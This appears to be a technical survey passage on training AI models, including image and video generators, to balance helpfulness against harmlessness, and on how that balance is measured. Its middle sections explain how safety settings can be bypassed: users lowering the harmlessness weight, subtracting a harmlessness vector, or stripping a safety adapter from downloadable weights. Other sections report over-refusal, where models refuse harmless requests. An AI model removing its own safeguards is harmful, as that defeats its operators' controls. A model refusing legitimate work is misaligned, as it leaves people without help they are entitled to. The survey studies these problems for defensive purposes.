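| Mixture and reward | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
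| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The model trained only for an equal balance achieved nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over prompt conditioning. Some of this gain may come from its two adapters, which have twice as many trainable parameters as the single adapter used for prompt conditioning. The weight is useful only when both roles vary together, since changing it barely affects any of the other variants.

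The main weakness of the evaluation is the scorers. The team graded every policy with the Safe RLHF team's unified reward and cost models. The paper cites reward models from the same source for training and names no others, so training and evaluation probably used the same two models. No independent judge checked helpfulness or harmlessness. Most of the competing methods also trained on these scores, which makes the ranking fairer, but a method that optimises harder can exploit more of the scorers' errors. Safe RLHF's advantage in helpfulness mostly disappeared when Kim and colleagues switched to broader scorers.

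The results for earlier methods also need some caution. Panacea barely improved on the untuned models, which is hard to reconcile with its original results. In this version, s and the shared strengths start at zero and the learning rate is one millionth, so the optimiser could move each of them by only about 0.0005 over 500 updates. Panacea may therefore have done poorly because the learning rate was too low, not because its design is worse.

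Average scores can also hide odd behaviour on individual prompts. When a user asked about manipulative marketing, LambdaMix at w = 0 declined and offered ethical strategies. At w = 0.5 it explained how false scarcity works and warned against it, and at w = 1 it described misleading discounts. The harmlessness score fell from 10.6 at w = 0 to 5.8 at w = 0.5, then rose to 7.8 at w = 1, even though that setting gave harmlessness no weight.

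### Who should set the weight

Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could lower the weight on harmlessness to get more harmful answers. They recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. The same concern applies to the Panacea example of children and chemists, since a child should not be able to choose the chemist's setting. The company running the service should set a permitted range for each type of account and let users adjust the weight only within it.

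Such a restriction is easier to enforce with mixed adapters than with prompt conditioning. If the weights are part of the prompt, a user can try typing different ones, but the adapter mixture is set outside the conversation, so the user's text can't change it.

Preference Vectors need more care because anyone who has the harmlessness vector can subtract it to make a model more harmful. Liang and colleagues tested this kind of subtraction, using negative coefficients to reverse a vector's effect. The method also requires the developer to train a model to be harmful. Developers should protect both the vector and the harmful model as carefully as they would any other dangerous model.

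Rewarded soups, Preference Vectors, Panacea and LambdaMix all let the user set relative priorities, but none of them guarantees a maximum average cost or share of harmful answers, even if the user can only choose weights within a permitted range. A weight that was safe enough may no longer be safe enough after a developer retrains the adapters.

The developer can limit which settings are available by testing them. For 95% confidence that at most 1% of answers are harmful, a single setting needs 299 answers with none harmful, but eleven settings that split the 5% allowance for error need 537 each. Testing the settings in an order fixed in advance, from the most cautious until the first failure, requires fewer answers. Each setting then needs only 299, and the developer permits only the settings that passed. Settings between the tested ones should stay unavailable, because harm doesn't always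 change steadily with the weight.

Someone could also remove the adapter. If safety training exists only in a separate file, leaving out that file restores the original model exactly. Setting CLEAR's gate to zero does the same. On a hosted service, only the operator can do either, and the greater risk is probably a software error that prevents the adapter from loading. Running a short set of test prompts at startup would catch that.

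With downloadable weights, anyone can remove the adapter. Merging the adapter into the main weights makes removal less convenient, though it gives no protection if the original model is public. LambdaMix's adapter can be merged once the developer has fixed w, but CLEAR's can't because its strength changes with every prompt.

*CLEAR* reports an exploratory test against attackers who slightly alter the model's internal activity. These attacks succeeded at most 18.4% of the time, compared with 31% to 54% for an ordinary adapter. But an attacker with that much access could instead switch the gate off. Developers of models with public weights should therefore build protection against the most serious harms into the main weights and use adapters only to adjust the balance on less dangerous requests.

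## Applying separate safety costs to images and video

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A denoising network then starts from random noise and removes some of the noise at each step, guided by the embedding, until it has produced an image or video.

Harm is harder to score in images and video than in a chatbot's answers. A cartoon of a rat is harmless by itself, but not as the answer to a request for a portrait of an ethnic group, so a scorer given only the picture will miss the harm. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the usual reward as sparse, because it appears only after the last denoising step. A single score at the end gives little information about which steps caused the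 problem. An image generator also can't decline a request and explain why, as a chatbot can, because it can only return an image.

### SafeSora and the weighted sum

The Peking University group behind Safe RLHF extended its approach to video in *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes what the group believes is the first dataset of human preferences for text-to-video generation. The dataset contains 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos and 51,691 comparisons. Real users wrote 44.54% of the prompts, and about half of all prompts could lead to harmful videos.

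Annotators judge each video together with its prompt. For helpfulness, they compare two videos on how well they follow the instructions, how physically correct they are, how much they convey and how good they look, then choose the more helpful one overall. For harmlessness, they check each video and prompt against 12 categories of harm before choosing the safer video. The team discards a comparison if only one of the two videos has a harm label and the annotator chose that video as safer.

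Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict in video. On potentially harmful prompts, judgments of the two disagreed 53.39% of the time. Open models often complied with such prompts, and most of their harmless videos were harmless because the models failed to follow the instructions.

The reward model agreed with annotators on 65.29% of comparisons and the cost model on 72.41%, whereas in Safe RLHF the reward model was usually more accurate. Harm may be easier to judge than quality in a video because a single frame often reveals it, while unnatural movement is visible only across many frames. A test of GPT-4o supports this explanation, since when given frames from each video, it agreed well with annotators on harm labels but poorly on preferences.

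Dai and colleagues give only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for their scorers, so the cost model has no meaningful zero at which to set a safety limit.

The team then tried best-of-N fine-tuning, in which the model makes several videos for a prompt and trains on the one with the highest weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. They applied this to a diffusion model and to a prompt refiner, a language model that expands a user's short request into a detailed one. Helpfulness scores rose clearly, but harmlessness scores hardly moved.

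The team points out that it is hard to train a diffusion model to refuse. The method may be another reason, because like best-of-20 for text, it can only choose among outputs the model already makes, and the weighted sum may rank a harmless video below a more helpful one. The prompt refiner seems a better place for refusals because it works with text.

### A safety limit for models that read images

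Models that take images as input but write text can refuse requests like any chatbot. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the full Safe RLHF method to three such models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

The BeaverTails-V dataset has about 32,000 prompts with images, covering 20 kinds of harm. Adding the images to the prompts raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 27.6%. In an earlier dataset, SPA-VL, adding the images raised the rate only from 4.0% to 10.8%.

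Each answer gets separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, and unsafe answers also get a severity level. The safety scale runs from −3 to 3. A bare refusal scores 0 or 1, while an answer with warnings and advice can score 2 or 3. The team appears to have relied on GPT-4o for much of this annotation and cites evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators.

The cost model uses the Safe RLHF loss with an adjustable weight on the safety labels. It needed more data than the reward model, as these accuracies show.

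| Training comparisons | Reward model (%) | Cost model, ranking (%) | Cost model, safe or unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 66.1 |
| 10,000 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| 30,000 | 86.3 | 80.4 | 89.7 |

With 5,000 comparisons, the cost model ranked answers only slightly better than chance. A developer who checked only the reward model might have started training far too early.

The ordinary multiplier update could make these models collapse, so Ji and colleagues put a ceiling on it:

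$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\nu_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(J_C - b))\big)$$

Here J_C is the average cost, b the limit, α the learning rate and ν_max the ceiling. In the published training curves, the multiplier quickly reached the ceiling, stayed there while the cost fell, then oscillated and finally dropped to zero. When the multiplier was fixed instead, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. Win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness both ended near 70% when the multiplier could adjust, whatever its starting value.

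Across the three models and five test sets, the tuned models beat their starting points in an average of 68% of comparisons on safety and 72% on helpfulness. The gap was wider on some tests, such as BeaverTails-V, where the tuned LLaVA-1.5 won 77.0% on helpfulness but only 57.9% on safety. PPO on safety alone won 95.7% of the safety comparisons there. A multiplier that ends at zero suggests that the policy's cost was already below its limit, so a stricter limit might have made the model safer. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons. If it also labelled the training data, the models may partly have learned to match its judgments rather than people's.

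These tests do not check whether a model refuses harmless requests because it ignores the image. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly refuses to explain how to move "these items" from Mexico to the United States when the picture shows drugs, but also refuses when it shows a suitcase. When the team swapped safe images into ten unsafe requests that a model had handled correctly, the model's pass rate fell by 50%.

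The remedy adds to each DPO pair an extra rejected answer that the model writes without seeing the image. This raised LLaVA's safety rate from 61% to 89%, compared with 82% for ordinary DPO. The method uses preference pairs and has no cost model. Ten requests are too few for a precise estimate of over-refusal, but swapping the image is an easy test to add to any similar project.

### Training image generators on safe and unsafe pairs

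DPO needs the probability of each response, which is hard to calculate for an image from a diffusion model. The diffusion version uses denoising error instead. It adds noise to an image and measures how badly the model predicts that noise. If ℓ is the tuned model's error, x⁺ the preferred image and x⁻ the other one, the loss is −log σ(u) with

$$u = -\beta\Big[\big(\ell(x^+) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)\big) - \big(\ell(x^-) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)\big)\Big]$$

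Training therefore lowers the error on the preferred image relative to the other. As with text, only this difference matters, so the model's error can rise on both images.

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first called SafetyDPO, uses this loss without a cost model. A language model writes a prompt containing one of 723 harmful concepts, then rewrites it without the concept, changing as little else as possible. The image generator then makes an image from each prompt. It is trained to prefer the safe image for both prompts, with the safe prompt included so that the model keeps its ability to generate ordinary scenes.

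The team trains one LoRA adapter for each of seven categories, such as violence and self-harm, then merges them. For each neuron, they compare the adapters' responses to 100 unsafe prompts sampled from the training data and keep the weights of the adapter that most often responds most strongly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the merged adapter left 4% to 9% of images inappropriate, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single adapter trained on all seven categories.

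Overall, the rate fell from 51% to 7% on the team's own test prompts and from 36% to 11% on I2P, a set of prompts from real users. The best competing method on the team's prompts, ESD-u, reduced the rate to 22%. ESD-u is a form of concept removal, which retrains a model so that a named concept no longer affects its pictures. The comparison somewhat favours AlignGuard because it learned from thousands of prompts and images, while ESD-u received only the seven category names. ESD-u had collapsed when the team gave it all 723 concepts.

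Liu and colleagues also tested two visual versions of a refusal. On harmless captions, they calculated FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, and CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their prompts.

| Preferred image for an unsafe prompt | Inappropriate images (%) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar but safe scene | 7 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
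| Warning sign | 16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Black image | 21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |

Using a similar safe scene as the target gave the best safety results, probably because it differs from the unsafe image mainly in the harmful part. The warning sign did slightly better on image quality. The safety comparison may have been unfair to the sign, since the team placed it over the unsafe image and some of the harmful content may have remained visible. A drawback of the safe scene is that users get something other than what they asked for without an explanation.

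SC-DPO adds a true cost model to this kind of training. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, build it from a pretrained image encoder and a small trainable layer. One part of its loss trains it to separate levels of harm, and another keeps the costs of safe images close together so that noise in the scores doesn't lead training to favour one safe image over another. To make the training pairs, the team repaints only the harmful part of an image. They report better safety and image quality than earlier methods. However, the cost model takes only the image as input, so it cannot detect harm that depends on the prompt.

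### Scoring pictures during generation

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, train an image generator with GRPO and no dedicated safety model. They use an existing scorer that places text and images in the same space, so that a picture lies close to a good description of it. The difference between the average positions of some safe and unsafe descriptions gives a safe direction v. If a prompt points the unsafe way, the reward for an image z_I becomes

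$$r = \frac{z_I \cdot (z_T + \alpha v)}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v \rVert} = \frac{z_I \cdot z_T + \alpha\, (z_I \cdot v)}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v \rVert}$$

where z_T is the prompt's position and α sets the strength of the shift. The numerator is a weighted sum of how well the image matches the prompt and how safe it looks. GRPO compares images for the same prompt, so the denominator cancels when it standardises the scores. The method is therefore a weighted sum with a preference weight of α, which applies only to unsafe prompts, rather like Llama 2's gate.

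It cut the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections from 646 to 15. The score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, though most versions were trained on GenEval-style prompts, which may explain part of that increase. Versions whose unsafe training prompts covered only nudity also produced less harmful content of other kinds.

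This reward still waits for the finished picture. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, score it earlier by estimating the final image from an unfinished one:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here z_t is the noisy image at step t, ε_θ is the noise the model predicts, and ᾱ_t is a known number that sets the mix of image and noise. Two existing detectors score the estimate for nudity and other unsafe content, and a small network learns to predict their combined score quickly.

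The generator stays frozen. Every few generation steps, a separate policy decides how strongly to steer the image away from unsafe content, and it intervenes only where the prompt and an unsafe concept would steer the image in the same direction. The policy's reward rises when the predicted harm falls, and drops when it makes large interventions or moves the image far from the original. The reward also includes a score for the final image's safety, appearance and match to the prompt. Han and Lee report that this method outperforms earlier ones on ordinary and adversarial prompts.

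The reward gives later reductions in harm more weight than earlier ones, which could encourage the policy to wait before intervening. Suppose the harm score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at a weight of 0.5, then falls back to 0.2 at a weight of 1. The policy loses 0.2 and then gains 0.4, a net gain of 0.2, although the image is no safer than before. The penalty on the final image gives some protection against this.

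Some work also puts explicit constraints on diffusion models, but for purposes other than limiting harm. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) uses multipliers to keep several rewards above chosen levels, which worked better than weighting them equally. A limit on harm would fit the same form, since keeping average cost below d is the same as keeping its negative above −d. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) is closer to Safe RLHF because it uses both a multiplier and a safety critic, which predicts during generation whether the result will break the constraint, but its constraint is against copying training images.

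### Changing only the text encoder

*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) retrains the text encoder instead of the denoising network, because changes to the denoising network can spoil harmless pictures. Its loss is L_u − λL_e, where L_u is how far the embeddings of safe prompts move, L_e is how far those of unsafe prompts move, and λ is a fixed weight. The method uses no cost model or image pairs and is closest to concept removal.

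SafeText removed about 99% of exposed body parts on each of four sets of unsafe prompts, and Hu and colleagues report little change to images for safe prompts. But the loss does not specify what the unsafe embeddings should become, so the replacement image may have little to do with the request. The main tests also cover only nudity, which is easier to detect than harassment or propaganda.

### What carries over from text

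| Method | Safety signal | What the signal judges | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSora | Trained cost model | Prompt and video | Weighted sum |
| Safe RLHF-V | Trained cost model | Prompt, image and written answer | Limit with a multiplier |
| SC-DPO | Trained cost model | Image | DPO-style loss |
| Han and Lee | Existing detectors | Unfinished and final image | Weighted sum |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Safe direction | Image | Weighted sum on unsafe prompts |
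| AlignGuard | Safe and unsafe pairs | Which prompt produced the image | DPO with adapters |
| SafeText | Labelled prompts | Prompt | Moves unsafe embeddings |

People can judge helpfulness and harm separately for images and video, and cost models can learn from those judgments about as well as they do for text. The multiplier also works when the output is text. But none of the image or video generators in the table was trained with a limit on average harm, and only SafeSora's cost model scored the output together with the prompt.

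A developer could run such an experiment with existing methods by training a SafeSora-style cost model with safety labels to set its zero point, applying it to estimates of the final picture, and enforcing the limit with a capped multiplier. The tests would need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as requests for anatomical drawings, classical nudes or war photographs. The ordinary captions used to measure image quality include few prompts like these, so a generator could produce poor images for all of them and still score well.

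Video models need a separate safety cost most. *Video Generation Models* (2026) lists safety alongside smooth motion, physical realism and other aims that are hard to balance by imitation alone. The open models in the SafeSora tests were often harmless only because they followed instructions badly, and models that follow instructions better will lose that protection.

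## Measuring whether the balance has improved

For chatbots, as for image generators, no single score can show that a method has improved the balance. Anyone judging such a claim needs to know how often the model gives harmful answers, how often it refuses harmless requests, how well it does ordinary tasks, and what people think of its answers.

### Harmful answers

Evaluations should measure the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer for both plain requests and jailbreaks, because the two results can differ widely, as they did for Safe RLHF.

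Older tests no longer separate the best models well. OpenAI's models had nearly reached the top score on the earlier tests, so for GPT-5.6 the company reports results on difficult conversations based on real use. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The main measure checks only whether an answer breaks a content rule, so a needless refusal passes.

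A broken model can also look safe. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama-3.1 using DPO with a very low KL weight of 0.01, its answers became so poor that the attack success rate no longer measured safety. Reading a few dozen answers would be enough to notice the drop in quality.

### Refusals of harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the usual small test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, including questions that use words with two meanings, questions that use violent words in safe settings such as video games, and questions about historical events. Another 200 questions are unsafe versions with as few changes as possible, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". A model that answers everything does perfectly on the safe questions but fails the unsafe ones.

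People sorted each response into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as refusing and then answering anyway. The table gives refusals in percent. A system prompt contains instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Safe, full refusal | Safe, partial refusal | Unsafe, full refusal | Unsafe, partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
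| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 | 2.0 |

Llama 2's system prompt greatly increased over-refusal but barely improved safety, since the model never fully complied with an unsafe question even without it. On both safe and unsafe questions, GPT-4 did better than Mistral with a safety prompt.

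Automatic scoring ranked the models in the same order as human scoring but gave different refusal rates. A search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-4's refusal rate on safe questions at 13.2%, compared with 8.4% when people labeled the answers. The search wrongly counted a helpful answer about a dead hamster as a refusal; the answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". GPT-4 as a judge missed most partial refusals. It also declined to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful answers, and dropping those from the evaluation would have made Mistral look safer.

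Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal a model's specific weaknesses, but passing it does not prove general strength. Its questions are short, in English, and not part of a longer conversation. They are also easy for newer models.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of prompts to build *OR-Bench*, a larger and harder test. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. It then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the new prompts were harmless. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

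The hard subset contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. This puts a model whose refusals helped select the prompts at a disadvantage against one released later. Cui and colleagues say that the full set gives a better idea of normal use.

Some refusals in the hard subset may also be correct. In a check against expert labels, the voting models wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts, so these could be concentrated in the hard subset. A developer should read the refused prompts before counting every refusal as an error.

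### Ordinary tasks and human judgment

Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following show whether safety training has damaged other abilities, but they mostly miss over-refusal because few of their questions sound dangerous. In the experiments on Suan, for example, DPO made over-refusal far more common but only slightly lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions.

People can notice problems that none of these tests cover, such as a safe answer that insults the user. They also judge simple questions consistently. The XSTest annotators agreed on whether a model had refused for 94% to 98% of responses, a much higher rate than people usually reach when comparing two answers for harmlessness. But people may lack the knowledge to judge specialist requests. Cui and colleagues found that hired workers were less accurate than the three voting models for this reason.

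Human win rates should come with the number of ties. When Pandit and colleagues compared CS-RLHF with P-SACPO on harmlessness, people preferred CS-RLHF for 127 prompts and P-SACPO for 97, and saw no difference for the other 948. The reported win rate of 51.3% counts each tie as half a win. Against SACPO, CS-RLHF won 554 comparisons and lost 509. If the two were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

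### When the grader also trained the model

Many papers evaluate a policy with the same reward and cost models used to train it. This is circular, because training teaches the policy to produce whatever those models score well, including outputs they score well by mistake.

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both vary by the same amount. If a developer selects answers that score two points above average, their true quality is on average only one point above average, and the other point is error. A second scorer with unrelated errors would score them about one point above average. Safe RLHF's helpfulness score fell similarly when Kim and colleagues switched to broader scorers.

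Different scorers can also give the same policy very different safety ratings. Pandit and colleagues ran two policies on the same 1,000 prompts and scored every answer with both the Safe RLHF cost model and their own classifier.

| Policy | Passed by the Safe RLHF cost model | Passed by the CS-RLHF classifier | Passed by the classifier and judged safe by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 786 | 714 |
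| CS-RLHF | 230 | 898 | 842 |

Both scorers rate the CS-RLHF policy as safer, so the direction of the result is fairly solid. The absolute safety rate is not, because one scorer passes 9% of Safe RLHF's answers and the other passes 79%. People confirmed at least 714 of those answers as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model had passed only 94, of which people confirmed 86 as safe, so it rejected at least 628 safe answers.

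The human labels also help show whether the CS-RLHF policy had learned to exploit its own classifier. If it had, people should have found more unsafe answers among those the classifier passed. They judged 6.2% of these answers unsafe for the CS-RLHF policy and 9.2% for the Safe RLHF policy. This is mild evidence against exploitation, although a safer policy would also produce fewer unsafe answers for the classifier to miss.

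On XSTest, people judged that the Safe RLHF policy handled 400 of the 450 prompts correctly. The CS-RLHF classifier gave a count of about 410, and the Safe RLHF cost model gave 32. A developer who used only that cost model would have concluded that the policy failed on almost every prompt.

To reduce circularity, a developer can hold back some human judgments and use them to train a separate scorer, preferably from a different base model. Another option is to use an unrelated language model as a judge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* does this, reporting win rates from Gemini 2.5 Flash alongside the reward and cost scores. A judge is independent only if it played no part in choosing the training data.

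The most direct check is to have people label a few hundred answers from the old and new policies without knowing which policy produced each one. If the automatic judge makes similar errors on both policies' answers, its comparison of the full set is probably sound. If it wrongly passes more of the new policy's answers, some of the measured improvement is not real.

### Comparing methods as curves

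A method that produces a safer but less helpful policy may only have moved along the existing Pareto front. The invented figures below show how to check.

| Policy | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, loose setting | 10 | 3 |
| Old method, medium setting | 5 | 6 |
| Old method, strict setting | 2 | 12 |
| New method A | 3 | 10 |
| New method B | 3 | 5 |

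Method A looks safer than the medium setting alone, but it only matches a mixture of the old settings. A developer could get the same 3% harmful answers and 10% needless refusals from the old method by sending two thirds of requests at random to the strict version and the rest to the medium one. Method B does better than any mixture of the old settings.

Most differences between the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested looked like method A. The rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of the hard harmless prompts. The January 2024 version refused only 12.7% of them, but it refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 was a real improvement because it was much safer with a similar over-refusal rate of 12.1%.

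A system prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses, without any training. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%. A fair comparison of two training methods therefore uses the same system prompt for both.

To draw a curve, a developer trains several policies with different safety limits, preference weights or KL weights, and gives each method the same number of attempts. Cherednichenko and Klypa did this by varying the KL weight. Raising it moved Suan steadily closer to the reference model, but had less predictable effects on DPO and SafeDPO. Hypervolume can summarise a curve in one number, but it doesn't show which part of the curve improved.

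Small tests make curves look more precise than they are. If a model refuses 10 of XSTest's 250 safe questions, its true refusal rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 2% to 7%, so two policies that refuse 3% and 5% of the questions may be equally good.

### How much of the conflict is real

Some requests, such as one for working instructions to make a nerve agent, have no answer that is both useful and safe. Better scorers and more training can't remove this conflict. The developer can only decide which quality takes priority, or have the model offer partial help, as OpenAI does with safe completions. The conflict also arises when the same question could come from a harmless user or an attacker. Röttger and colleagues suggest it may be worth refusing a question about staging a massacre for a TV show if that stops attackers from using fiction as a cover.

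In other cases a good answer exists, but errors in the scorers or training data count against it. The Safe RLHF cost model's reaction to alarming words is one example. Llama 2 may have a similar problem. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 XSTest questions that use violent words in a safe context, and partly refused the other. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" mostly appeared in unsafe contexts in its safety training. Adding harmless examples with the same words should reduce both problems.

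Training can also fail when the judgments are correct. DPO refused far more harmless requests than Suan when both were trained on the same preference pairs, although Suan's lower refusal rate came with some loss of safety.

A developer can find out which problem is responsible by collecting requests that the policy handled badly and asking an expert to write the best possible answer to each:

- If the expert cannot write an answer that is both useful and safe, the conflict is real.
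- If the expert can, but the cost model gives that answer a positive cost or the reward model scores it below a refusal, the scorers need correcting.
- If both scorers favour the expert's answer and the policy still refuses, the training method is at fault.

### Does the prompt set a ceiling?

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that a prompt with only one purpose limits how well any answer can score on several qualities, and that more sampling cannot raise this limit.

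The evaluation used 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt, sampled from a Llama 3 model with only instruction tuning. The harmful prompts came from the Safe RLHF data and the ordinary ones from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers. A language model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Llama Guard checked safety. On harmful prompts, more than 30% of answers got the lowest helpfulness score. On ordinary prompts, the share of answers scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than two percentage points as the number of answers per prompt increased.

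The team then trained policies with DPO on pairs chosen from these samples. They measured harmlessness as the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as safe on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, and helpfulness as the win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| DPO on safety | 90.38 | 35.90 |
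| DPO on helpfulness | 30.00 | 68.32 |
| DPO on both, 16 samples per prompt | 99.52 | 54.41 |
| DPO on both, 32 samples per prompt | 99.61 | 53.04 |
| DPO on both, 64 samples per prompt | 99.42 | 54.33 |

Their remedy, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), changes the training prompts:

1. Find harmful prompts on which the model's answers average less than 3.5 for helpfulness.
2. Have a language model combine each one with an unrelated harmless request, in four different wordings.
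3. Sample eight answers to each wording, and discard the wording if all eight are safe or all eight are unsafe.
4. Keep the wording with the largest gap in reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and train on those two answers with DPO.

MORA reached 96.54% on harmlessness and 79.13% on helpfulness when it used 5,856 such examples in place of the ordinary safety data and took its helpfulness data from UltraFeedback. The two closest competitors reached about 95% and 94% on harmlessness, and 69% and 70% on helpfulness. The gain is large, but it is only weak evidence for the explanation.

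The sampling experiment cannot show how good an answer a prompt allows. A larger sample measures the share of good answers more precisely but should not raise it. The best answer should improve with sample size, but even the best of 64 answers from one model may be worse than an expert's. The scoring rules also limit how high helpfulness scores can go. The judge must ignore danger and give the lowest score to an answer with no useful information, so a bare refusal always scores badly. A scorer that gave credit for safe alternatives, like OpenAI's, would raise that limit on the same prompts.

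MORA also leaves the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness unresolved. In one example, a user asks how to balance the chemical equation for burning methane and how to make a bomb. The MORA model explains the equation and refuses to help with the bomb, so all the extra helpfulness comes from the harmless request. Learning to refuse part of a message and answer the rest is useful, but a request for bomb instructions alone still has no answer that is both fully helpful and safe.

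A simpler explanation is that safety data made up mostly of refusals teaches a model to be unhelpful, and MORA's examples prevent this because their preferred answers are also useful. The ceiling would then come from the training data and method. To test this, the team could train another model on the same harmful and harmless requests as separate prompts, choosing the answers in the same way. If that model did equally well, combining the requests would not be the cause of MORA's improvement.

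Llama Guard 3 both helped to choose MORA's training pairs and graded its harmlessness, so the harmlessness result is partly circular. The team did not test over-refusal or jailbreaks. The order of training also still affected helpfulness, which scored 73.23% when the model was trained for harmlessness first and 64.38% when it was trained for helpfulness first. Harmlessness was above 99% in both cases.

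In this study, training on helpfulness alone lowered the model's harmlessness from 46.73% to 30.00% with HelpSteer2 and to 38.46% with UltraFeedback. In the PbCRL experiment, however, a policy trained only on helpfulness beat its starting point in 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons.

Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that becomes more willing to follow instructions fails more often. A judge comparing two answers can reward the clearer or more careful one even when both are safe. Training for helpfulness may therefore make a typical answer less harmful while making the model more likely to comply with the worst requests, a difference that a single average over all prompts would hide.

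### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Cards from the second half of 2026 generally report low over-refusal but uneven progress on harmful requests.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave more undesirable answers to single harmful ones than other recent models. In June, it had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 may therefore have only traded some helpfulness for harmlessness, without improving the balance between them.

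OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in safe completions, with fewer unnecessary refusals. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As OpenAI cautions about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a lack of observed failures in refusal tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

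Users can experience far more refusals than a test of the model alone suggests. In June, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But outside testers found it refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The system had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model partway through. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

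These figures may be consistent, because the tests covered different subjects and Fable has extra classifiers that can block a request. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced wrongly blocked requests but deliberately kept a wide safety margin on cybersecurity. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks high-risk, so a single over-refusal rate can't apply to every user.

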